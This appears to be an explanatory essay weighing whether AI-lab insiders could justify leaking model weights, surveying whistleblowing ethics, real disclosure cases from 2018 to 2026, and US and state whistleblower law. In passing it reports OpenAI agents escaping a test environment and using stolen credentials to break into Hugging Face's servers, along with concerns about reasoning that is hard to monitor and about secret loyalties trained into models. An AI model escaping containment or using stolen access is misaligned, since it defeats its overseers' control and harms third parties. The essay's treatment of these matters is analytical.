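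Davis (1996) argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that the standard theory doesn't fit real whistleblowers. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the commission investigating the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Most people would call Boisjoly a whistleblower, even though his testimony came too late to save the crew. Davis thinks whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in what they reveal, and he derives their duty "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*).

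Davis's theory gives an insider a strong reason to testify but almost no reason to leak weights. On this view, an engineer who helped build a model for illegal surveillance has a stronger duty to speak than a colleague who wasn't involved. The engineer can end their complicity by refusing to continue and telling the truth about the work. Releasing the model wouldn't end the surveillance, and would make the engineer partly responsible for what strangers did with the copies.

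Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, considers people who take and disclose classified information in broadly democratic states. She argues that none of the usual objections, that such people break promises, betray their country and cause harm, shows the practice is always wrong. Her own objection is that leakers challenge how the state uses its power by crossing the boundaries a democracy has set around its secrets. She calls this "political vigilantism".

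Delmas thinks leaking can still be right under three conditions. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or policies that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should generally have tried lawful means first, unless these would be useless. And the leaker should take serious precautions to limit the harm, such as choosing the recipients carefully and editing the material.

Delmas argues that Edward Snowden met all three. He made no complaint inside the NSA, but four of its employees had already tried lawful means and suffered for it. One of them, Thomas Drake, had gone to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. He later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges just before the trial. Snowden also worked with journalists who edited what they published. Chelsea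 Manning, an army analyst who gave WikiLeaks about 750,000 documents, didn't take enough care with diplomatic cables that named people who had spoken in confidence. Delmas counts this against Manning but thinks the benefit to public debate may outweigh it.

A private lab has a weaker claim to secrecy than a democratic state because no voters chose its leaders, but this doesn't necessarily make a release easier to defend than Snowden's leak. Delmas defends whistleblowers because they inform the public, which can then debate what to do. Someone who publishes a model decides for everyone who should have it, before the public can debate the question.

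Rahul Sagar, a political theorist who writes about state secrecy, is stricter. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics* quotes his three threshold conditions: the disclosure must concern an abuse of public authority, rest on "clear and convincing evidence" and not pose a disproportionate threat to public safety. Leakers must also use "the least drastic means" and reveal their identity, so that the public can examine their motives. Sagar lets leakers stay anonymous in rare cases of gross wrongdoing, according to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013). Delmas accepts anonymous leaks more readily, because whistleblowers who give their names can lose their careers and freedom.

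Sagar thinks leaking should stay illegal even when it is right, because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, finds this too restrictive and thinks Sagar overestimates the damage leaks cause. Sagar himself doubts that his rules will produce many whistleblowers. In *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, he argues that people have little incentive to give their names, since managers and colleagues can then retaliate.

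Knowing the leaker's name would also help after a model leak, because outsiders could check whether a competitor or a foreign government had paid the leaker. They can't check this for the anonymous person who leaked LLaMA. Even with a name, they would find out only after the model had spread.

### Which conditions a release can meet

Serious harm is the easiest requirement to meet, because the misuses that insiders fear most, such as a seizure of power, are among the worst things a government or company could do. Good evidence is harder to find. A signed contract for illegal surveillance might convince an impartial observer, but a suspicion that executives are planning a coup is more likely to rest on an overheard remark, a strange request and a meeting the insider did not attend, each of which could have an innocent explanation.

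Releasing a model isn't a last resort just because one manager has refused to act. An insider can still go to the board, then to regulators, legislators and courts, and then to the press. Giving internal documents to a journalist may break a contract or a law, but it doesn't release the model. An insider therefore can't call a release the last resort while an unauthorised disclosure of information might still work. Delmas's exception for useless routes does apply to labs, but Snowden could point to what had happened to Drake and the others. An insider at a lab would need comparable evidence, such as what happened to earlier complaints about the same project, and not just a general distrust of the people in charge.

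Most releases would fail the test of proportionate means. Nobody can reliably remove only the dangerous abilities from a general model, the way journalists can remove an agent's name from a document. An insider could limit the harm by giving the weights to one trusted recipient, but publishing them gives up control over who receives them. Publication is also about the most drastic means available, so it meets Sagar's standard only if everything milder would fail. Delmas thinks deluded whistleblowers pose almost no danger as long as they try lawful means and minimise harm, but a person who publishes weights has given up on minimising harm.

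An old or weak model might pass the test, since its release would do little damage. Miqu, the Mistral model that a customer's employee leaked, seems to have been such a case. But releasing a model too weak to threaten anyone is also unlikely to restrain a powerful organisation. De George's final condition, strong evidence that the act will prevent the harm, is hard to meet even with a leading model, because the organisation still has its own copy and usually has far more computers than the people who download it.

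### When the people feared control every lawful route

Suppose a lab's chief executive and a head of government plan to use a secret model to end free elections. The board obeys the executive, and the regulator and prosecutors obey the head of government. The country's newspapers no longer dare to criticise either leader. An engineer discovers the plan and could release the model's weights.

Several arguments for restraint lose their force here. Delmas holds that nobody has a duty to respect a tyrannical distribution of power, and that people may have a right, or even a duty, to interfere with it. The engineer needn't try lawful routes that are certain to fail. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to existing institutions can mean deferring to biased ones. The colleagues who advise silence are either in the plot or afraid of it, so their advice is poor evidence about what is best.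 If only the engineer both knows the plan and can reach the weights, the unilateralist's curse doesn't arise. The engineer can't ask the public for permission, but many people might accept the dangers of a leaked model if the alternative were a permanent dictatorship.

This is a serious argument, and someone who rejects it has to accept that restraint might, in some possible world, allow a tyranny to succeed. Its main weakness is that it compares releasing the model with doing nothing. The engineer could instead send the evidence to journalists, courts and governments in other countries. Let q be the probability that the plot is real, r the chance that a release would stop it, and s the chance that sending the evidence abroad would. If H is the harm of the takeover and C the extra harm that the release would cause, the release is the better choice only if

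q × (r − s) × H > C

With q at 50 per cent, r at 10 per cent and s at 8 per cent, the takeover would have to be more than a hundred times as harmful as the release. A permanent dictatorship might be that much worse than a wave of cybercrime, but is unlikely to be that much worse than an engineered pandemic. If s is as large as r, no takeover would be harmful enough to justify the release. And s may well be that large, because conspirators still need many people to cooperate while they prepare, and evidence of the plan gives those people a reason to refuse that a copy of the weights doesn't.

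The engineer might answer that the conspirators also control foreign newspapers and governments, so s is zero. But a group that powerful would hardly fear citizens who had downloaded its software. If its control is incomplete, there is still some way to get the evidence out.

The engineer would also struggle to know that q is high. Someone who believes that everyone in charge is in a plot can treat each rejected complaint as further proof, which makes the belief hard for them to correct. Others may encourage the belief on purpose. For example, a foreign intelligence service that wanted the weights would have good reason to convince an employee that the lab was planning a coup, and might forge messages to do so.

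Other insiders will apply the same reasoning to their own suspicions. Suppose that over the years 10,000 people are able to release a frontier model. Ten of them face a real conspiracy, and one in a hundred of the others wrongly becomes convinced of one. If everyone who sincerely believes there is a conspiracy releases the model, there will be ten releases in response to real conspiracies and about a hundred in response to imaginary ones. The true numbers are unknown, but real conspiracies are probably much rarer than sincere mistakes about them. A rule that allowed release only when the insider had documents that would convince an impartial observer would prevent most of the mistaken releases. But an insider with such documents would usually do better to send them abroad instead of the model.

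The exception is a secret loyalty trained into the model, because the weights may be the only proof of it. If every authority in the country answered to the plotters, giving a copy of the weights to a few competent examiners abroad could be defensible. Their findings could expose the plot without a wider release, although their own government might take the model from them.

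## AI insiders who disclosed concerns and kept the model secret

Disclosing information is easier to justify than releasing a model, but an insider will also want to know whether disclosure works. Since 2018, AI insiders have resigned in public, signed open letters, and taken their concerns to journalists, regulators and outside experts. Some changed company policy or stopped a product. Others lost their jobs over alleged disclosures, and two of the most prominent disputes date from the autumn of 2026.

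### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. In April 2024 he announced on the forum LessWrong that he had left because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more capable models. He didn't mention at first that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have forbidden him to criticise OpenAI. He expected the refusal to cost him shares he had already earned. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, puts their value at nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

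Kokotajlo wrote in May that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company but wasn't yet sure what he would say, and that he was a bit scared of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation in Vox of OpenAI's exit agreements. The agreements barred former staff from ever criticising OpenAI or revealing that the agreements existed, and people who refused to sign could lose their shares. OpenAI had apparently used such terms since 2017. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the terms had stayed secret because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and then couldn't talk about them.

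OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wouldn't cancel any former employee's vested shares, so Kokotajlo apparently kept his. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision, although Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had approved it. OpenAI also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements and to release former staff from it unless the obligation was mutual. Anthropic removed similar terms from its own severance agreements that summer.

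Leaking a model couldn't have achieved this, because weights contain no information about employment contracts. Piper could check the agreements before she published, and OpenAI could fix the problem by changing them. But the reform depended on OpenAI keeping its promises. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, and only five have said that OpenAI released them (it may have released others who never mentioned it). OpenAI's promises also didn't stop another AI company from using the same terms, and none of this addressed Kokotajlo's original worry about how fast OpenAI was building its models.

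### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free. The signatories warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and said confidentiality agreements kept them from telling the public what they knew. They asked AI companies to do four things:

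1. Stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to report their concerns.
3. Support a culture of open criticism.
4. Refrain from retaliating against employees who share confidential information about risks.

The signatories accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets, and they made the fourth request only for cases where other processes had failed. So even insiders who wanted much more freedom to speak didn't ask for a right to hand over a model.

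OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that April. Google didn't comment. In July OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. Five senators then questioned Altman about the agreements. It isn't publicly known whether the commission acted, but the affair influenced later bills to protect AI whistleblowers.

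The companies' response was uneven. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked at whether they had said publicly that confidentiality agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety problems. According to AIWI, in the January 2026 edition of the grades, Anthropic got full marks, OpenAI and Google got 7 out of 10, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got zero.

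Most of the named signatories have done well since. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. But they were well known and had rare skills, and a contractor or junior engineer might have more trouble finding another job.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

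Two years later, a far larger group spoke out at much less risk. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The group soon grew to 1,171.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not yet call for a slowdown.

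Signing the statement took little courage and was hardly dissent, because management supported it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The statement also asked nothing of the companies themselves, which could all sign and continue at the same speed while they waited for governments to act.

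It did, however, show worried employees how many colleagues agreed with them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. An insider who wrongly believes that nobody else at the company is concerned may act alone, thinking that only a drastic step will help. Leaking a model wouldn't correct that belief, and would probably speed up the race the signatories feared.

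### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

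Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. Their researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems.

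In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he feared that the pressure to race would lead Anthropic to cut corners, but that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He didn't accuse the company of any hidden wrongdoing. He left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI, so his warning could cost him money if it hurt the industry.

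The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and by 13 September the first one had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Gizmodo mocked Sharma's letter for its vague talk of a world "in peril" from many crises at once. Coxon's warning was much more direct, though Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023.

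paddo thinks the posts spread because Coxon's colleagues agreed with them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as intended), replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

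This support confirmed that people inside Anthropic held the beliefs Coxon attributed to them, but couldn't show that the beliefs were correct. Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate. Amodei shared the same fears but drew a different conclusion from them. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be needed, whereas Amodei had written the day before his interview that pacing AI didn't mean halting training.

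Some sceptics pointed out that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had evidently planned the announcement with the press. People who leave with a message often do this, and it doesn't affect whether the message is true.

The effect in Congress was immediate but limited. Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days. The bills they suggested ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, and one senator proposed a bipartisan special committee on AI. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. But the House had only four more working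 days before the November elections, and its Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought such extreme predictions usually damaged a person's credibility.

Interest continued into October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify to the city council, which was considering its own safety bills and whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

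Coxon got people with inside knowledge to state publicly how dangerous they thought their own work was. Outsiders would have learned nothing about those views from a leak of Anthropic's weights, and the company could have talked about the theft instead. But his resignation didn't stop the AI race, and Anthropic could replace him.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's 22 cases

The best-known insiders aren't typical. AIWI's *Case Studies*, last updated in March 2026, covers a wider range of insiders in 22 cases, 16 of them anonymous. One of the six named cases is Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter. The table shows the other five.

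| Insider | Company | Concern | Outcome, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | A product that could help an authoritarian state with surveillance | Google ended the product |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | The risks of language models, and the suppression of research about them | Google changed some of its policies and internal structure |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook, now Meta | Algorithms that spread harmful content | Her disclosures influenced EU and British law |
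| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and harmful pictures from an image generator | Microsoft changed the product |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | The safety of its driver-assistance software | Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles, and Krupski won two legal cases |

Poulson's case in 2018 is the closest to that of an insider who fears misuse. Google was planning a censored search engine for China, and Poulson objected internally before he went public. Many of his colleagues also protested, and Google dropped the project. Leaking the software would not have stopped Google from launching it.

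In four of the six named cases, the insiders first complained internally and turned to outsiders when that failed. Jones still works at Microsoft, and Krupski's dispute with Tesla was ongoing in 2026. Several of the others have founded non-profit organisations.

AIWI writes that all six named cases had some impact on the company, but this isn't a success rate, because AIWI counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact and a case that had attracted no scrutiny would probably not be in the collection. Its staff chose the 22 cases from more than 70 they had found. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, invited the ones it covered to review what it wrote about them, and didn't ask the companies for their side. Its list of outcomes is also weak evidence that the disclosures caused them. A US regulator, for example, was already investigating crashes involving Tesla's software before Krupski's documents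 reached the press.

The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and OpenAI and xAI account for 11 of them. They are better evidence of what worried insiders than of what their disclosures achieved. One concerned an internal Meta policy that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. In three others, including one at Anthropic, insiders raised concerns about military or government use of AI, but only after the contract or deployment was under way. This is a weakness of disclosure as a way to prevent misuse, because someone who finds out late may have no time for an investigation, even if the evidence is good.

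Some companies also try hard to identify people who leak information. According to AIWI, OpenAI built a tool that searched internal messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information.

### Earlier dismissals over alleged disclosure

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, because he believed it was sentient. He was concerned for the AI itself rather than about what Google might do with it. Google rejected his claim and dismissed him the next month for breaking its employment and data security policies. Even if he was wrong, publishing the transcripts did little harm to anyone but him, and it let anyone judge his evidence. Most AI researchers thought he was wrong.

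OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in the spring of 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the team that Leike helped lead. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK wrote at the time that it wasn't clear what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had only shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for comments.

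### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

A similar but much more public dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The dispute followed a serious accident, which OpenAI revealed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 September the news site The Information, drawing on a leak, reported safety concerns that a technique behind OpenAI's latest model, Astra, could make the model's reasoning harder for people to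 monitor.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on confidential material. On 1 October it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Early reports suggested that some of the material had gone to an outside AI safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). On 9 October the company said it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

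OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It didn't specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

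Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They write that they acted in line with the company's mission and its working norms at the time. They deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit models that people can't monitor. They also mention rumours about a memo shared with the board and say OpenAI never raised that allegation with them.

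Each of the three describes something different:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job. By the researchers' account, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still developing its policies as it went along, and he made every effort to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which required a lot of contact with outsiders. He says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
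- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang said colleagues would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

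Neither side disputes that all three researchers worked on safety, that OpenAI dismissed them after an internal investigation, or that Korbak had an official role in dealing with METR. OpenAI's accusation concerns information, not model weights. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke any rules and why the company chose to dismiss them.

The disagreement about Korbak may be over how clear the rules were. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while he says they were still taking shape. The policy in force in August and his messages to METR would probably settle this, and the committees that received the letter could ask to see both. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish them, since they could contain confidential material or personal details. But until someone independent has examined them, outsiders have only the accounts of the researchers, who have reputations to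 protect, and OpenAI, which has reason to deny that it punished people for their work on safety.

The accounts could each be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule in good faith, and OpenAI might have punished a minor breach more severely because their work was inconvenient. Wang's case fits least well with a campaign against contact with outsiders, because the reason she says she was given had nothing to do with outsiders. But it would be a coincidence for three colleagues who knew each other's work to commit unrelated offences that all came to light at once, unless a single investigation uncovered them.

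Working with METR allowed its investigators to question OpenAI's staff about the Hugging Face break-in and publish their findings without anyone releasing the agents' model to the public. The weights wouldn't have contained a record of what the agents had done or what OpenAI's staff knew.

The arrangement didn't protect the people who made it work. An employee in Korbak's position has to give investigators frank answers while satisfying an employer that wants to control what information gets out and has a legitimate interest in keeping some of it secret. In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to set clear rules for working with them. They feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to give METR less access.

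If other employees believe they can be fired even for authorised contact with an investigator, some will stay silent. Others may decide that the approved routes are useless, which is the belief most likely to lead a frightened insider to do something drastic.

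## What whistleblower law protects

If an AI lab dismisses someone for reporting a danger, that person can usually win compensation only if a statute covers the report. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids, so an insider whose report no statute covers may have little to rely on except publicity. European and British laws are broader, though few employees of the leading American labs can use them. These laws all protect people who disclose information, but none gives an insider a right to hand over a model.

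### Five questions to ask of any statute

A whistleblower statute forbids an employer to punish someone for a particular kind of report, known as a protected disclosure. Whether it would help a given insider depends on five things:

1. Whom does it cover? Employees usually qualify, but contractors, former staff and outside testers may not.
2. What may they report? Some statutes cover only breaches of the law, while others also cover dangers.
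3. To whom may they report it? Managers and regulators are the usual recipients, and journalists rarely count.
4. What must the employee prove? Employers seldom admit that they dismissed someone for speaking up.
5. What can the employee win? The remedy may be the old job, lost pay, or only a court order.

A claim can fail on any one of these questions. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to protect staff of listed companies who report fraud. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed parent. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covers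 contractors' employees.

The fourth question matters most when both sides have a plausible story. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a court with equally thin evidence would have to rule against whichever side bore the burden of proof.

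### Dangers that are not yet illegal

Congress has protected American whistleblowers one industry at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy (1978), the federal government (1989), airlines (2000) and Wall Street (2010). AI has no such law, so staff at AI companies must fit their concerns into laws that Congress wrote for workers in other fields.

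Most whistleblower statutes for private companies protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, which works well in an industry with detailed safety rules. A nuclear engineer who sees a dangerous shortcut can usually point to the rule it breaks. Few federal rules govern how a lab trains or tests a model, so an AI researcher who sees something equally dangerous may have no rule to point to. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained of this gap in protection.

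Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They think it unclear whether any current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the escape and warned a government agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of danger, but only those from government employees.

Companies that work for the government are a partial exception. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code protects employees of federal contractors when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a breach of law connected with a federal contract. A similar statute covers defence contractors. An engineer at a lab with a government contract may therefore have more protection than an engineer at a lab without one. It is less clear how far the statute covers dangers unrelated to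 the contract, and it doesn't cover work for the intelligence agencies in the same way.

The gap also matters less to insiders who suspect illegal conduct. If a company plans to read its customers' private messages unlawfully, an employee in California can report the plan under the state's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected breaches of any state or federal law. Someone who thinks that a lawful military contract is immoral, or that a lawful training run could end in disaster, is in a much weaker legal position.

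### California and New York

California was the first state to address this gap for AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish certain safety information. It also forbids them to punish or silence certain employees who report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk".

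That phrase covers only the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

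California's SB 53 wouldn't cover many of the misuses that might lead an insider to release a model. If executives used an obedient model to help them rig an election, for example, the model wouldn't have escaped anyone's control or acted without human oversight. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. An employee could still report an illegal plot under California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 adds little for employees who worry more about how their leaders will use a model than about what the model will do by itself.

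It also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across evidence of danger wouldn't qualify, and neither would a contractor. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

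Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or another covered colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

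New York's RAISE Act imposes similar safety duties on AI developers but doesn't itself protect staff who report a breach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds such protections in SB 53 and in a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026. New York has less need for them because its general labour law already covers reports of lawbreaking and of any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors in every industry, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. An engineer in New York may therefore be better protected than one doing the same work in San Francisco. But anyone reporting to a public body must usually try to tell the employer first, except in cases such as imminent danger.

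### Securities law and stock-market listings

Sarbanes-Oxley covers AI companies that are listed on the stock market. Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are already listed. The law would cover a private lab once it sold shares to the public and had to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its employees would then be protected if they reported suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

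The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC itself, and provides double back pay if their employer retaliates. Private companies can also break securities law, for example by deceiving people who buy their shares, so staff don't have to wait until their company is publicly traded to report it. Whistleblowers can also receive a share of the fine, which may matter to someone about to lose their career.

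Both laws protect investors, so they help with AI safety only when a company has deceived investors about a danger. If a lab told investors that its model had passed a safety test for biological weapons risk when it had failed, an employee could report the lie. A lab that openly admitted the failure and released the model anyway might be more dangerous to the public, but its employees would have nothing to report under securities law.

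Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted after Dodd-Frank, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can punish a company for the wording of its contracts even if nobody tried to report anything. It brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

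OpenAI whistleblowers made this kind of complaint to the SEC in 2024. According to Luskin, they alleged that the company's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required approval before disclosures to federal authorities, and made staff give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. But the rule wouldn't stop a lab from discouraging a warning to a health agency about a dangerous model.

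### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a federal bill for AI staff, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would let employees, independent contractors and former staff bring claims. LegisTrack's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that Representative Jay Obernolte, also a Republican, sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460, on the same day.

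The bill would protect two kinds of report. The first concerns security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, so the bill would protect an employee who warned that a colleague could easily steal the weights. The second concerns an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

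Congress took the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law for government employees, which judges have been interpreting for decades. They consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required the danger to be catastrophic. A test result showing that a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus would probably be specific enough. A general fear that superintelligence will kill everyone, like the one Jacob Coxon expressed when he left Anthropic, might not be. Employees wouldn't have to be right, as long as their belief was reasonable.

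The bill would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. It leaves out journalists and private safety organisations. So even if it had been law in October 2026, the fact that METR was investigating OpenAI would not have been enough to protect Tomek Korbak's communications with METR.

The employee would have to show only that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, meaning it played some part in the decision. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same test, and the Supreme Court held in 2024 that an employee needn't prove the employer meant to retaliate. Suppose a lab dismissed a researcher three weeks after a safety report and blamed a missed deadline.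 An email in which her manager complained about the report could be enough to shift the burden of proof to the lab. The lab might still win by showing that it always dismissed people who missed such deadlines.

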